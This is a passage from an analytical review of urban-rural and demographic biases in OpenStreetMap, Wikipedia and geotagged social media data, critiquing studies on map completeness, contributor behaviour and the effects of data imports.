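*Mapping the Completeness and Positional Accuracy of OpenStreetMap Road Data* (2025) compares OSM with the Census Bureau's TIGER road files in each county of the contiguous United States. It uses three indicators of completeness and positional accuracy, meaning how closely a road's position on one map matches its position on the other. Both were better in metropolitan counties than in nonmetropolitan and rural ones.

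The comparison is partly circular, because the American map began as an import of TIGER's 2005 edition. The Bureau has revised its files every year since. If the 2005 file put a farm road 50 meters from its true position and neither the Bureau nor a volunteer has moved it, the two maps agree and both are wrong. If only a volunteer has corrected the position, the correction counts as an error in OSM. The OpenStreetMap Wiki acknowledges that when the two maps differ, it is hard to tell good editing in OSM from bad data in TIGER.

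These errors should mostly favor rural counties, where fewer people edit the imported data. Metropolitan counties still scored higher, which makes the direction of the finding more believable, and the real gap may be wider than the measured one. The circularity could instead favor cities if contributors who copy newer TIGER releases into OSM by hand do so mainly there, because agreement would rise without anyone having checked a road. A comparison with aerial images would avoid both problems.

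Agreement about where a road runs also doesn't show whether a car can use it. In *TIGER data quality*, a discussion on OSM's community forum, a contributor explains that the bicycle route planner cycle.travel treats rural "residential" roads from the import as unreliable if they are still tagged as unreviewed and have no recorded surface. Later edits are weak evidence that a road is usable, because in several counties somebody has added the local speed limit of 45 miles per hour to every road at once, possibly including drainage ditches that the import recorded as streets.

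### Sidewalks in Maryland

A reference source can have its own urban bias even if it is independent of OSM. Nichols, Groth and Quinn (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Completeness of OpenStreetMap Sidewalks*, compared OSM with Google Street View, Google's collection of photographs taken from the road. They sampled 141 census tracts in Maryland, split equally among three levels of population density, and placed 50 random points on the roads of each tract. Reviewers recorded whether each source showed a sidewalk at each point.

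Over all points with photographs, OSM and the photographs agreed 78.3% of the time in low-density tracts and 47.5% in high-density ones. Agreement was higher in low-density tracts because most country roads have no sidewalk, and the two sources agree when neither shows one. Among points where the photographs do show a sidewalk, OSM had it in 19.7% of cases in low-density tracts, 26.9% in the middle group and 35.4% in high-density tracts. Almost all the disagreement came from sidewalks missing in OSM, which showed a sidewalk at only nine of the 2,429 points where the photographs show none.

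OSM was also more likely to be missing sidewalks in tracts where more residents belonged to racial and ethnic minorities. The odds that OSM included a sidewalk were an estimated 89% lower at the top of the minority-population ranking than at the bottom, though this estimate is very imprecise. The ranking index runs from 0 to 1, so the 89% drop is the effect of moving across the whole range, not one percentile as Nichols and colleagues describe it. They tested density and ethnicity in separate models. Denser tracts had both more minority residents and better coverage, so each model probably understates the effect it measures.

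Street View had no photographs at 947 of the 7,050 points, and 689 of those 947 were in low-density tracts. The comparison therefore excluded the most rural roads, and its rural results cover only the better-photographed areas.

### Shops and services in four European areas

*The Divergent Geographies of Urban Amenities* (2025), from the University of Pisa, compares OSM with Google Maps in Vienna, Nice, Gothenburg and Versilia, a string of towns on the Tuscan coast. The researchers searched for health services, restaurants, shops, sports facilities and similar places within a radius of 8 kilometers. OSM returned more places in all four areas. Based on the percentage differences in the study, it returned about 1.4 times as many as Google in Versilia, three times as many in Gothenburg, five times as many in Nice and twelve times as many in Vienna.

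These ratios are weak evidence of which map is more complete. More than half of OSM's entries in Nice, 7,075 of 13,599, were private swimming pools. Google's API returns at most about 60 places of each type per request, so a single request covering Vienna would return about 60 pharmacies even if the city had hundreds. With the search radius reduced to 1,200 meters, Google had more entries than OSM in Versilia and Gothenburg, but OSM still had more in Nice and Vienna.

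The study concludes that OSM systematically underrepresents amenities on the edges of cities, but its test of suburban areas within a 15-minute walk only partly supports this. Google had more places in Versilia and Nice, the two had about the same number in Gothenburg, and OSM had more in Vienna, partly because it included another 485 private pools. Nobody visited the sites, so some of Google's extra shops may have closed. Equal totals can also be misleading, since the two maps showed the same number of pharmacies within the smallest radius in Gothenburg, but in different places.

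### Machine-traced buildings

Software can now supply many of the buildings that volunteers have not drawn. *From Footprints to Functions* (Oostwegel, Schorlemmer and Guéguen, 2025) presents OpenBuildingMap, a dataset of almost 2.7 billion buildings. It starts with 613 million buildings from OSM, then adds 1.6 billion that Google traced from satellite images and that do not overlap any in OSM, and 483 million from Microsoft that do not overlap any from the other two sources. OSM supplies 23% of the total.

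The measure of completeness was the percentage of built-up tiles that contain a building in the new dataset. The tiles are about 150 meters wide and cover the world, and a satellite-based map of settlements shows which ones are built up. Across countries, this percentage showed no clear pattern by human development, whereas OSM alone did show one. Most countries also had no clear difference between city and countryside, but coverage was better in cities in the United States, Japan and Morocco, and better in the countryside in Australia.

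A tile with one of its thirty houses mapped counts the same as a tile with all thirty mapped, so the measure can reveal blank areas but not thin coverage. Some large gaps remain in the comparison because neither company's data cover China, South Korea or Taiwan.

Machine-traced building outlines also contain errors. Microsoft's data include more than 340,000 false buildings in the sea along the coast of Spitsbergen, and they merge groups of houses in central Kathmandu into single jagged shapes. Oostwegel and colleagues deleted all outlines in mapped water, which removed ships and rocks mistaken for buildings but also real houses on stilts. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared Google's and Microsoft's outlines with OSM in five cities and found a close match in Houston and Berlin but gaps in Accra and Caracas,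 where informal settlements are common. Machine tracing may therefore reduce the bias between countries while leaving some of it inside cities. The OSM community has so far refused to import the outlines in bulk because of the false detections and imprecise shapes.

The larger limitation is that an outline does not show what a building is used for. Oostwegel and colleagues could assign a use, such as housing or education, to 39% of buildings overall, including 61% of those from OSM, 45% of those from Microsoft and 29% of those from Google. All of these uses come from OSM, either from tags on the building or from what volunteers had mapped in or around it. In the United States, the areas with many known uses correspond to the densely populated ones.

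Even the 39% includes many guesses. If OSM marks an area as residential and nobody has mapped the church in it, the dataset classes the church as housing. In Greece, the same procedure classed many homes in farming areas as agricultural buildings. About nine in ten of the buildings with a known use are classed as residential, which is also what applying a single label to whole districts would produce.

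### A walk through Othello

In *Global Contributors, Local Maps*, Sterling Quinn (2026) studied the OpenStreetMap coverage of Othello, a farming and food-processing town of 9,001 people in eastern Washington State. He chose the town because outsiders have no special reason to map it. He read its entire OpenStreetMap history and then, on January 31, 2026, walked both sides of its two main commercial streets, 6.8 kilometers of sidewalk, recording every business, church, office and nonprofit with a visible name.

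In OSM, Othello's streets are largely complete and accurate, and most of its building outlines, parks and schools are present. But of the 154 institutions Quinn recorded on foot, only 29 (18.8%) appeared in OSM as anything more than a building. Two of those 29 had the wrong name after a change of owner. The food bank, the police department and the school district's headquarters were all missing.

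| Type of institution | Seen on the street | In OSM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chains | 26 | 13 | 50.0% |
| All others | 128 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Latino-oriented institutions | 30 | 4 | 13.3% |

The gap between chains and other institutions is far too large to be chance. The only block where every institution was mapped was a plaza with a Walmart, a Taco Bell and two auto-parts stores, while some blocks of small businesses had none mapped. Latino-oriented businesses were mapped about as often as other local institutions, so the divide in these data is between chains and independents. But more than 79% of the town's residents are Hispanic or Latino, so a map that omits independent shops omits much of what serves this majority.

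The edit history suggests why chains are mapped better. A volunteer or marketing firm anywhere in the world can add web addresses and opening hours to hundreds of a chain's branches at once, which isn't possible for a family-owned market. One consulting firm edited Othello's Walmart while editing Walmarts across the country. Paid editors from technology companies, who first appeared in Othello in 2015, worked mainly on the road network, driveways and parking lots.

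Since 2007, 122 people had edited the map of Othello, but only seven had done so on more than five days. Quinn linked 43 of them to Washington or Oregon through their profiles or the places they usually edited. These 43 were 35% of the contributors and accounted for 52% of the days of activity. Only a few seemed likely to live in Othello or visit it regularly. One contributor, probably a student at a university 115 kilometers away, added ten local businesses in late 2025, including some of the few Latino-oriented ones on the map.

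Othello is one town, and Quinn covered only its main streets, so the exact shares will not apply elsewhere. But the pattern fits OpenBuildingMap's global results. Distant volunteers, and now machines, can supply the shapes of roads and roofs, but the names and uses of buildings still come largely from people who have been there.

Street-level photographs could reduce that dependence, since a remote volunteer or a program can read shop signs in them. Othello has extensive free imagery of this kind from 2023, but Quinn found little evidence that its mappers use it. More remote places may have no such photographs, as the gaps in Maryland's Street View coverage suggest. Mappers also cannot tell from a 2023 photograph whether a shop is still open.

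## Surveys and edit histories of contributors

The county regressions could not explain why so few rural people write about or map their own surroundings. Researchers can survey contributors to learn who they are, and use edit histories to see where they contribute and for how long. Both sources are incomplete, and few studies combine them.

### Surveys of editors and mappers

The OpenStreetMap Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the map, does not know how many women take part, because user accounts record neither gender nor age. It relies mainly on voluntary surveys for this information. The largest survey (OpenStreetMap Foundation, 2021) received 4,228 responses in four weeks, of which 2,958 were complete. The foundation advertised it on social media, mailing lists and website banners, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or what the response rate was. Mappers who follow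 the project's mailing lists were probably more likely to answer than those who map a single village and don't follow the lists.

The respondents came from at least 121 countries, but 54% of the complete responses were in English and another 25% in German or French, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's slides. Only 27 complete responses were in Chinese. The foundation's summary lists demographic questions about gender and country of residence but none about living in a city or the countryside, so the survey can't show whether rural people are underrepresented among mappers.

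Smaller surveys have the same weakness. A survey of users of MapComplete, a tool for editing OSM, found that about 10% of respondents were women and that the most common age was between 30 and 40. These figures cover only the people who answered a survey about one tool, but the shortage of women is so large that self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The *Editor Survey Report April 2011* reported that 91% of Wikipedia editors were men, their average age was 31, and 61% had at least an associate's or bachelor's degree. Those figures are now 15 years old. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, surveys editors every two years and scheduled its next full round for 2026. It has traditionally sampled from a known population of eligible editors and sent each person selected a personal link. The *Community Insights 2025 Test* tried showing invitations on the wikis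 instead. This is less work for the foundation, but if it reaches different people, a change in results between rounds may reflect the new method rather than a change in the editors.

Surveys are more useful when researchers can link the answers to what people did. Shin, Gardner and Solomon (2025), in *Diagnosing spatial and temporal biases of OSM contributors*, analyzed the edits of 265 mappers whose gender and age they knew. Men made more contributions than women whatever their age, and men under 25 or over 54 made the most. Women contributed to fewer countries. Shin and colleagues describe this as a more limited spatial interest, but it may also mean that women spend more of their effort on places they know. If so, recruiting more women could help add local detail that the map lacks. The sample is too small and too self-selected to show which interpretation is right.

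### How few people add local knowledge

Edit histories include everyone who edits, so they avoid the bias that arises when only some contributors answer a survey. The research lead of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, who posts online as nukeador, used them to look for mappers with local knowledge in countries where the team works. The research lead counted the people who, in 2022, made changes that a volunteer could not easily make from a satellite image.

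| Country | Local-knowledge changes | People who made them | People who made half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 50,239 | 713 | 3 |
| Mexico | 38,556 | 1,078 | 5 |
| Kenya | 7,415 | 313 | 3 |
| Senegal | 2,338 | 172 | 3 |

On average, about 3% of the contributors made about 75% of the changes. The method leaves out road names, which usually require local knowledge, and includes imports and the work of paid mappers, who tend to make many edits. Some of the three people in Kenya may therefore be employees or live elsewhere. Despite these flaws, the results still show that coverage in these countries depends on very few people, and one person losing interest can leave a noticeable gap. The number of contributors also fell over five years in most of the 33 countries that the team examined, while the number of mapped buildings and roads kept rising.

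Othello's map also depends on a few people. Only two contributors edited it on more than ten days, and Quinn notes that some of those with the most detailed local knowledge edited it on only one day.

### The places mappers return to

In *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’* (2018), Thebault-Spieker, Hecht and Terveen examined whether contributors move on to new places as they gain experience. They traced every OSM mapper in the contiguous United States through February 2014, then removed imports, other automated edits, and anyone with fewer than five contributions. That left 28.0 million edits to nodes by 23,329 people. For each three-month period in a person's history, they recorded how widely the edits were spread, which county had the most, and what shares fell in rural counties (NCHS levels 5 and 6) and in high-poverty counties, where at least 20% of residents are poor.

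The title of Thebault-Spieker and colleagues' paper refers to an earlier finding that the most productive Wikipedia editors behave differently from other people from their first day. The paper found a weaker version of this for geography. The median mapper among the most active 1% took part in 13 quarters but had only five different main counties, whereas someone who chose a new county each quarter would have had 13. The median mapper in the next 9% was less settled, with three main counties over five quarters.

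People were more consistent about the kind of place they edited. Those who built most of the map mostly started in cities and kept editing there. For the typical mapper in the top 1%, the rural share of edits varied by only 11 percentage points across the middle half of their quarters, and the high-poverty share by only two. Part of this stability arises because a share that is always close to zero has little room to vary. Consistency cannot be measured for the 71% of mappers who were active in a single quarter, but they made only about 4% of the edits.

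As with Wikipedia articles, whether this amounts to neglect of rural areas depends on what the edits are compared with. Rural counties had about 15% of the population and received a roughly proportional share of the average mapper's edits, but they make up 63% of all counties. High-poverty counties were underrepresented by both measures, with 14% of the population and 24% of the counties but only about 10% of the average mapper's edits.

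Thebault-Spieker and colleagues also argue that too few people specialize in rural areas relative to the rural population, but their numbers only weakly support this. In their study, 3,126 people, or 13% of all mappers, usually made at least half of their edits in rural counties, where 15% of Americans live. Among the most active 1% of mappers, the share is about 12%. The gap is much clearer for poverty, since only 9% of mappers, and about 5% of the most active ones, concentrated on high-poverty counties. Rural America thus had nearly as many dedicated mappers as its share of the population would predict, but far too few for its land area. Johnson and colleagues blamed the same ratio of places to people for weak rural articles on Wikipedia.

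Specialists made only 38% of the edits in rural counties and 26% of those in high-poverty counties. People who worked mainly elsewhere made the rest. Among the rural specialists, just 27 people made a quarter of all the manual rural edits in the country.

Rural specialists also left sooner. They were active for an average of 1.65 quarters, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and specialists in high-poverty counties averaged 1.55. These differences are statistically significant but small, and they may not mean that rural residents give up more easily. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues mapped the main counties of the seven most prolific rural specialists, and several contained national parks or forests. A visitor who maps hiking trails on vacation and then goes home would count as a rural specialist who left early.

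### Recruiting new mappers or redirecting existing ones

If contributors rarely change the kind of place they edit, persuading urban mappers to take up rural counties looks difficult. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues recommend retaining existing rural mappers and recruiting people with a strong interest in a poorly covered region. Their example is a mapper in northern Maine who, over several quarters, contributed mostly to its very sparsely populated counties. They expect less from people who map national parks, because these mappers probably ignore the towns nearby. The counties around the Grand Canyon, for example, include part of the Navajo reservation, one of the poorest in the United States.

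If another 27 equally productive people had specialized in rural counties, the number of hand-made rural edits would have grown by roughly a quarter. Usually only one in a hundred mappers becomes that active, so an ordinary campaign would need some 2,700 recruits who each made at least five edits to find 27. Finding and supporting people who already edit a great deal in their first weeks would probably take fewer resources than recruiting widely.

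The study is limited evidence against redirection because it observed mappers choosing for themselves what to map. Humanitarian campaigns have persuaded volunteers to trace tens of millions of buildings in places they will never visit. *Understanding Geographic Bias in Crowd Systems* (Thebault-Spieker, 2017), the dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, proposes tools that would tell contributors more about underserved areas, on the theory that people fall back on the places they know. Redirection therefore seems realistic for tracing roofs and roads, though not for details that require a visit.

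### A gravity model of contributions

How much a contributor needs to be nearby depends on the type of content. Thebault-Spieker, Halfaker and colleagues (2018), in *Distance and Attraction*, measured this with a gravity model, which social scientists use to predict trade, travel or phone calls between two regions. The simplest version copies the formula for gravity in physics:

F = M₁M₂ / D²

F is the flow from one region to the other, M₁ and M₂ are their "masses", and D is the distance between them. For air travel, mass could be population. Many more people fly between New York and Los Angeles than between New York and Bangor, Maine, because Bangor is small, even though it is much nearer.

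For online content, the flow is the number of contributions that people based in one county make about another. M₁ is the number of contributors in the home county who edit elsewhere, and M₂ is the number of people, wherever they live, who contribute to the target county. The study did not assume that distance counts as a square. It estimated the exponents from the data:

ln F = β₀ + β₁ ln M₁ + β₂ ln M₂ − β₃ ln D

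The coefficient β₃ is the friction of distance. The higher it is, the faster contributions decline as places get farther away.

Suppose a group of editors can choose between a city 200 kilometers away that attracts 1,000 contributors and a rural county 40 kilometers away that attracts 20. The city has 50 times the mass but is five times as far away, so with β₁ and β₂ equal to 1 it receives 50 ÷ 5^β₃ times as many edits, where β₃ is the friction of distance. With a friction of 2, as in physical gravity, the city receives twice as many edits as the county. With a friction of 1.05 it receives about nine times as many. With a friction of 0.1, distance hardly matters and the city receives about 43 times as many, so edits concentrate in places that are already popular.

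Thebault-Spieker and colleagues fitted the model separately to 561 types of content in Wikipedia, OSM and eBird, a project in which birdwatchers report sightings. The table shows some of their estimates, with the proportion of contributions that would remain if the distance doubled and nothing else changed.

| Type of content | Friction of distance | Left after distance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: golf | 0.10 | 93% |
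| OSM: electricity towers | 0.66 | 63% |
| eBird: ladder-backed woodpecker | 0.85 | 55% |
| Wikipedia: politics | 1.05 | 48% |
| eBird: purple finch | 1.45 | 37% |
| OSM: addresses in San Diego | 2.58 | 17% |

Most of these results make sense. Golfers travel and are interested in famous courses everywhere, and large steel towers are easy to spot in satellite images, but few people follow the politics of distant counties. Birdwatchers have to be near a bird to report it, and they may not bother to report a common finch when they travel. The San Diego addresses, which had the highest friction, probably come from one resident's bulk upload, so that figure is weak evidence about ordinary mappers. Wikipedia's topics had fairly similar frictions, mostly lower than eBird's. Those in OSM ranged from nearly as low as Wikipedia's to higher than eBird's.

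The model fits very well, with a median pseudo-R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.99 for OSM, 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.74 for eBird. The figures for OSM and Wikipedia are less impressive than they look, because a version without distance did almost as well. The mass of a county is the number of people who contribute to it, so the model predicts that counties with many contributors get many contributions, which is nearly true by definition. It does not explain why some counties attract more contributors. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues suggest that cities and wealthy areas may have kept an early lead because places with more content attract more editors, but they did not test this.

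Their estimate of how much content is local does not depend on the model. Only 26% of Wikipedia contributions and 23% of OSM contributions concerned the contributor's home county. For eBird, the study gives 57% in one passage and 43% in another. Few contributors state where they live, so the researchers assumed each person lived in the county they had contributed to most. No other choice of county could produce a higher local share, so the figures for Wikipedia and OSM are upper limits. However, the researchers counted neighboring counties as non-local, even though many people know those counties well.

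For recruitment, friction matters more than the average local share. Wikipedia and OSM groups often hold "editathons", where newcomers learn to edit together, usually in cities because it is easiest to attract enough people there. New editors from these events may well write about low-friction subjects, such as golf courses, anywhere. But on high-friction subjects they will mostly write about the city, which may widen the gap that the organizers hoped to close. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues would prefer to spend some of the money for editathons on finding people in underserved places. They also suggest telling readers when no local person has worked on an article about their area, and asking them to add what they know.

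### Where local editors and sources are scarce

Local contributors are scarcer in some parts of the world than others. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite Hecht and Gergle's 2010 finding that between 75% and 93% of anonymous edits to geotagged Wikipedia articles were non-local, depending on the language edition. Content that requires a visit is more local, but about half of geotagged photos on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, still came from people outside their home region.

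*Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (2015), by Sen, Ford and colleagues, compared countries and found, according to Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, that foreigners wrote almost all of the articles about sub-Saharan Africa in most language editions of Wikipedia. The lack of local editors probably compounds the lack of local sources that Sen and colleagues found in countries with weak publishing industries. A new editor in a town without a newspaper may know a lot about the town and still have nothing to cite. Recruiting such a person would help Wikipedia less than OSM, which accepts what a mapper has seen on the street.

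### The dispute over imports

With so few local volunteers, OSM can fill empty areas quickly only by importing data. Supporters argue that an imperfect road map is much more useful than a blank one, and that thinly populated counties might wait decades for volunteers to survey every road. They also expect a well-started map to attract newcomers. Opponents think imports take away the most satisfying work, because drawing the first map of your own town is more fun than correcting someone else's. In *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"*, a post to an OSM mailing list, Frederik Ramm (2017) wrote that the question had until then been largely a matter of belief, and that the general mood favored building up data fast.

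Bulk imports and automated edits can also introduce errors. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, contributors had to delete a first TIGER import in November 2006 because the data were faulty, and the TIGER data in the map today come from a later import. *ML Updates for OpenStreetMap* (2024) describes similar risks with newer automated methods. Software may place a building on top of a road or another building, which a person would notice, and it lacks knowledge of local culture and language. OSM has a code of conduct for automated edits partly because one unsupervised upload can damage a large area.

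The TIGER import also made it possible to test whether imports discourage volunteers. Because of an oversight, about 60% of American counties received a complete version of the census map and the others a less complete one. Nagaraj, in *Essays on the impact of digital information on innovation* (2016), treated this as a natural experiment, an accident that divides places into groups much as a researcher might have. He compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups start with 10 active mappers per county, and a few years later the counties with the complete map have 15 and the others have 20. The first group gained five and the second ten, so the method would estimate that the fuller import reduced the gain by five mappers per county.

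The real comparison went in the same direction as this invented one. Counties with the complete map ended up with fewer active users, fewer contributions and less new information built on the imported roads. The published study, *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities*, covers more than 350 million contributions by over 577,000 people and also links the fuller import to lower long-run quality. Nagaraj's explanation is that people lose the chance to feel that the basic map is theirs. This fits the finding that the most committed users were not discouraged, since they presumably felt involved already.

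Comparing each county with its own past largely controls for the enormous differences in size and population among American counties, since a county's area does not change. It would be a more serious problem if the incomplete files covered places where mapping was about to grow rapidly anyway. Because the files were incomplete through an oversight in handling the data, this is less likely than if someone had chosen the counties deliberately.

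Densely populated urban areas benefited from the complete map, but the overall effect was negative, so the losses must have fallen mainly on less dense places, which already had the fewest volunteers. The import that gave rural America so many map features per resident may therefore have made it harder for rural mapping communities to form.

Nagaraj recommends that project managers hold back some existing data so that newcomers have something to create from scratch. The experiment only partly supports this advice, because it compared a complete import with a less complete one and can't show what would have happened with no import. The closest available example of that is China, where the rural map is sparse. The study also measured contributors' activity and map quality, but a driver in rural Montana may care more about having any road map this year than about a more active mapping community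 in ten years. Importing the roads but leaving shops, clinics and footpaths to local people might be a sensible compromise, though nobody has tested it.

### Culture and road-safety tags

Yin and Thebault-Spieker (2025) studied OSM tags related to road safety and did not find the pattern by income and population density that earlier research had led them to expect. Automation, education, diversity and politics shaped the tags, according to ACM CSCW, the research conference where Yin presented the work. The study also found signs that automation may hinder tagging by people, which would extend Nagaraj's result from the number of contributions to the descriptions of roads. This evidence is weaker than Nagaraj's, because few people might have added tags anyway in places with a lot of automated editing.

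*Mind the map*, an earlier comparison of countries, found strong correlations between how people take part in OSM and aspects of national culture such as individualism, the pace of life and the acceptance of unequal power. Participation also correlated with income per head. Rich countries tend to be more individualistic, so correlations across countries cannot easily separate the effects of culture and income. If culture does matter independently of income, a recruitment campaign that works in one rural region may fail in another that is equally poor and sparsely populated.

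## Counts of geotagged posts and the people behind them

Geotagged social media posts have an urban bias, as Wikipedia does, with fewer posts per resident in rural areas than in urban ones. Although a geotagged post usually comes from someone who is at the location, unlike a Wikipedia article, which anyone can write from a distance, many of the posts from rural places come from visitors.

### Twitter, Flickr and Foursquare

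In *A Tale of Cities*, Hecht and Stephens (2014) compared American counties on three platforms. They collected 56.7 million geotagged tweets from 1.6 million users over 25 days in August and September 2013, and 52 million geotagged Flickr photos uploaded by about 522,000 people before November 2012. They also used 11.1 million check-ins from about 122,000 users of Foursquare, an app for recording visits to bars, shops and other venues.

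Hecht and Stephens assigned users to home counties before counting, because a tourist's tweets from Yosemite are poor evidence about the people who live nearby. Under the plurality rule, a user's home is the county where they posted most. Under the n-days rule, it is any county where they posted at least twice, ten or more days apart. The table shows the ratio of the figure for core urban counties (NCHS level 1) to the figure for the most rural ones (level 6).

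| Measure | Plurality | n-days |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter: users per resident | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Twitter: total tweets per resident | 5.3 | – |
| Flickr: photos per resident | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Flickr: median photos per user | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Foursquare: users per resident | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| Foursquare: check-ins per resident | 23.1 | 18.4 |

The 3.5 ratio covers only people who geotagged a tweet during those 25 days, not all Twitter users. The 5.3 figure counts every tweet those people had ever posted, with or without a geotag.

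Hecht and Stephens also conclude that urban information is of higher quality, but their evidence for this is weaker. Flickr photos had more tags in more urban counties, with a rank correlation of 0.26 under the plurality method and 0.11 under the n-days method (1 is a perfect match). Urban tweets mentioned other users slightly more often, while rural tweets were slightly longer.

The number of Flickr users per resident showed no significant urban advantage, probably because of tourists. Even after the home rules were applied, nine of the ten counties with the most Flickr users per resident contained a national park or a similar attraction. With no rule applied, San Juan County, Colorado, which has few residents and a scenic highway, had 1.19 Flickr users per resident.

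Foursquare had by far the largest gap, and Hecht and Stephens argue that it had "more or less failed" in rural areas. They suggest that people in counties with few venues have little reason to check in, and that the app's competition to become the "mayor" of a venue may not suit rural communities. They did not test either explanation. Their data also included only check-ins that users had shared on Twitter, so some of the gap may come from Twitter. But even the lower ratio of 8.7 is well above any ratio they found for Twitter or Flickr, so Foursquare likely did have a shortage of rural users.

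### Which neighborhoods produce geotagged tweets

Counties are too large to show much about age, income or ethnicity. *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets* (Malik, Lamba and colleagues, 2015) used block groups, census areas with about 1,400 residents on average. The study collected 144.9 million geotagged tweets from the contiguous United States between April and July 2013. It used the plurality rule to place 2.6 million users in 215,795 block groups, about 12 per block group on average.

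They first asked whether these users could be a random sample of the population. If they were, a block group with twice the people would have about twice the users. In the equation

log U = a + b log P

where U is the number of users and P the population, b would be 1. Malik and colleagues checked the method on the number of men, who are spread almost evenly over the country, and got a b of almost exactly 1. For users who geotag, b was 0.49, so doubling the population went with only about 40% more users.

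Some of that shortfall comes from assigning users to places where they don't live. A commuter who tweets mainly from the office, for example, is counted as living there. About 65% of users had tweeted from more than one block group, and 509 block groups had more assigned users than residents, with the highest ratios at airports.

For users with at least five tweets, Malik and colleagues then fitted a spatial error model, which accounts for similarities between neighboring areas. The table shows their coefficients converted into the predicted change when one group of residents doubles and everything else stays the same.

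| Group of residents that doubles | Coefficient | Change in users who geotag |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 10–17 | −0.10 | −7% |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.39 | +31% |
| Aged 30–49 | 0.06 | +5% |
| Aged 50–64 | −0.18 | −12% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.10 | +7% |
| Asian | 0.11 | +8% |
| Black | 0.04 | +3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.02 | +1% |
| Rural | −0.06 | −4% |

An extra $10,000 in median income predicted 1.7% more users. The study's text overstates the effects in its table a hundredfold. It reports that 1% more residents aged 18 to 29 predicts 39% more users, but because both variables are logged, a coefficient of 0.39 means 0.39% more users. Young adults are still by far the strongest predictor, and the ethnic differences are small. These results describe neighborhoods, so they don't show that Asian or Black residents themselves geotag more.

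Doubling is the wrong comparison for the rural effect, and makes it look tiny in the table, because many block groups have no rural residents. The model predicts about a third fewer users in a block group with 1,000 rural residents than in one with none, if land area and everything else are equal. But rural block groups are much larger, and the model predicts more users in larger areas, perhaps because more people pass through them. The county ratios are therefore a better guide to the overall gap.

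Within metropolitan areas, geotagged posts come disproportionately from the center. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) shows that Manhattan had more than its share of the New York area's geotagged tweets and Brooklyn had less, although Brooklyn has more people. In the Atlanta area, Fulton County, the most urban county, had more than its share, and most of the surrounding counties had less.

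### Facebook's count of Italian villages

A platform's rules can also leave rural people out of the data. Facebook tells advertisers how many users an ad could reach in a given place, and demographers have used these estimates as a kind of census. Rama, Mejova and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Ads as a Demographic Tool to Measure the Urban-Rural Divide*, requested them for Italy's municipalities, of which 270 are urban, 2,303 suburban and 5,405 rural. Facebook gave no usable figure below 1,000 users. The average rural municipality has 2,700 inhabitants, so more than a third of them had to be on Facebook for the municipality to get a usable figure. A standard request returned a figure for 81% of urban municipalities and 19% of rural ones.

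Rama and colleagues got around the minimum by requesting a combined user count for a village and a larger town, then subtracting the town's count. If the town has 5,000 users and the pair has 5,400, the village has about 400. This method raised rural coverage to 55% and urban coverage to 90%.

Facebook's estimates were still poor measures of population. They differed from official figures by an average of 71% in rural municipalities and 55% in urban ones, mostly because they were too low. They also changed a lot between requests two weeks apart. In one of the five rounds, Facebook reported people "living abroad" for nearly every rural municipality, and in another for almost none, so the conclusions of a rural migration study that used a single round could depend heavily on which round it was.

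### Posts by visitors

Many studies treat a geotagged post as the view of a local person. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, tested this assumption on 62 million tweets from two datasets, 15.4 million Flickr photos and 7.8 million check-ins from Swarm, Foursquare's later check-in app. They compared plurality and n-days with two other rules for finding a user's home. The geometric median rule uses the point with the smallest total distance to all of a user's posts, and applies only if the user has at least five posts, half of them within 30 kilometers of that point. The location field rule looks up whatever the user wrote as their location in their profile on a map.

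The rules can each assign the same person to a different place. Suppose a nurse lives in a rural county and drives 45 kilometers along a straight road to a hospital in the city. Over several months she posts 8 tweets from home, 10 from the hospital, and 5 from a weekend fair 20 kilometers from home, in the county between her home county and the city. Her profile still names the distant town where she grew up.

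| Rule | Reasoning | Home county |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The hospital has the most tweets, 10 of 23 | The city |
| n-days | Only the tweets from home and the hospital are at least 10 days apart | Her real home and the city |
| Geometric median | The fair has the smallest total distance to all 23 tweets (410 km, compared with 485 km for the hospital and 550 km for home) | The county between |
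| Location field | The profile names her childhood town | A distant county |

Only n-days includes the county where she lives, and it adds the city as well.

In *Defining and Predicting the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (2018), Kariryaa, Johnson and colleagues asked 132 American Twitter users where they lived and compared their answers with the locations each rule inferred. Plurality and the geometric median were right more than 80% of the time at the county level. The location field was at least as reliable when it contained a usable location, but often it didn't, and the mapping software assigned a Florida location to one user who had written "here and there". The n-days rule did worst because it often assigned several homes to people who had only one.

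Plurality's errors may favor bigger cities. One man in the survey had moved from Chicago to a small town in Maryland, but plurality still placed him in Chicago because of his old tweets. Another lived in Pueblo, Colorado, but tweeted mostly from Denver, so plurality placed him there. If such errors are common, plurality undercounts people in small places, which would help explain why Hecht and Stephens found a wider urban-rural gap on Twitter with plurality than with n-days.

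Johnson and colleagues found that a median of about 75% of posts were local across all their datasets and rules. This figure excludes posts by people for whom a rule could find no home. In the larger Twitter dataset, the n-days rule found no home for 40% of users. In that dataset, 82% of tweets were local in counties where more than 90% of residents were urban, compared with 63% in counties where fewer than 10% were.

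Raw tweet counts by place therefore understate the shortage of tweets by rural residents. If a city had twice as many tweets per resident as a rural county, and these local shares applied, the city would have 2.6 times as many tweets by local people per resident.

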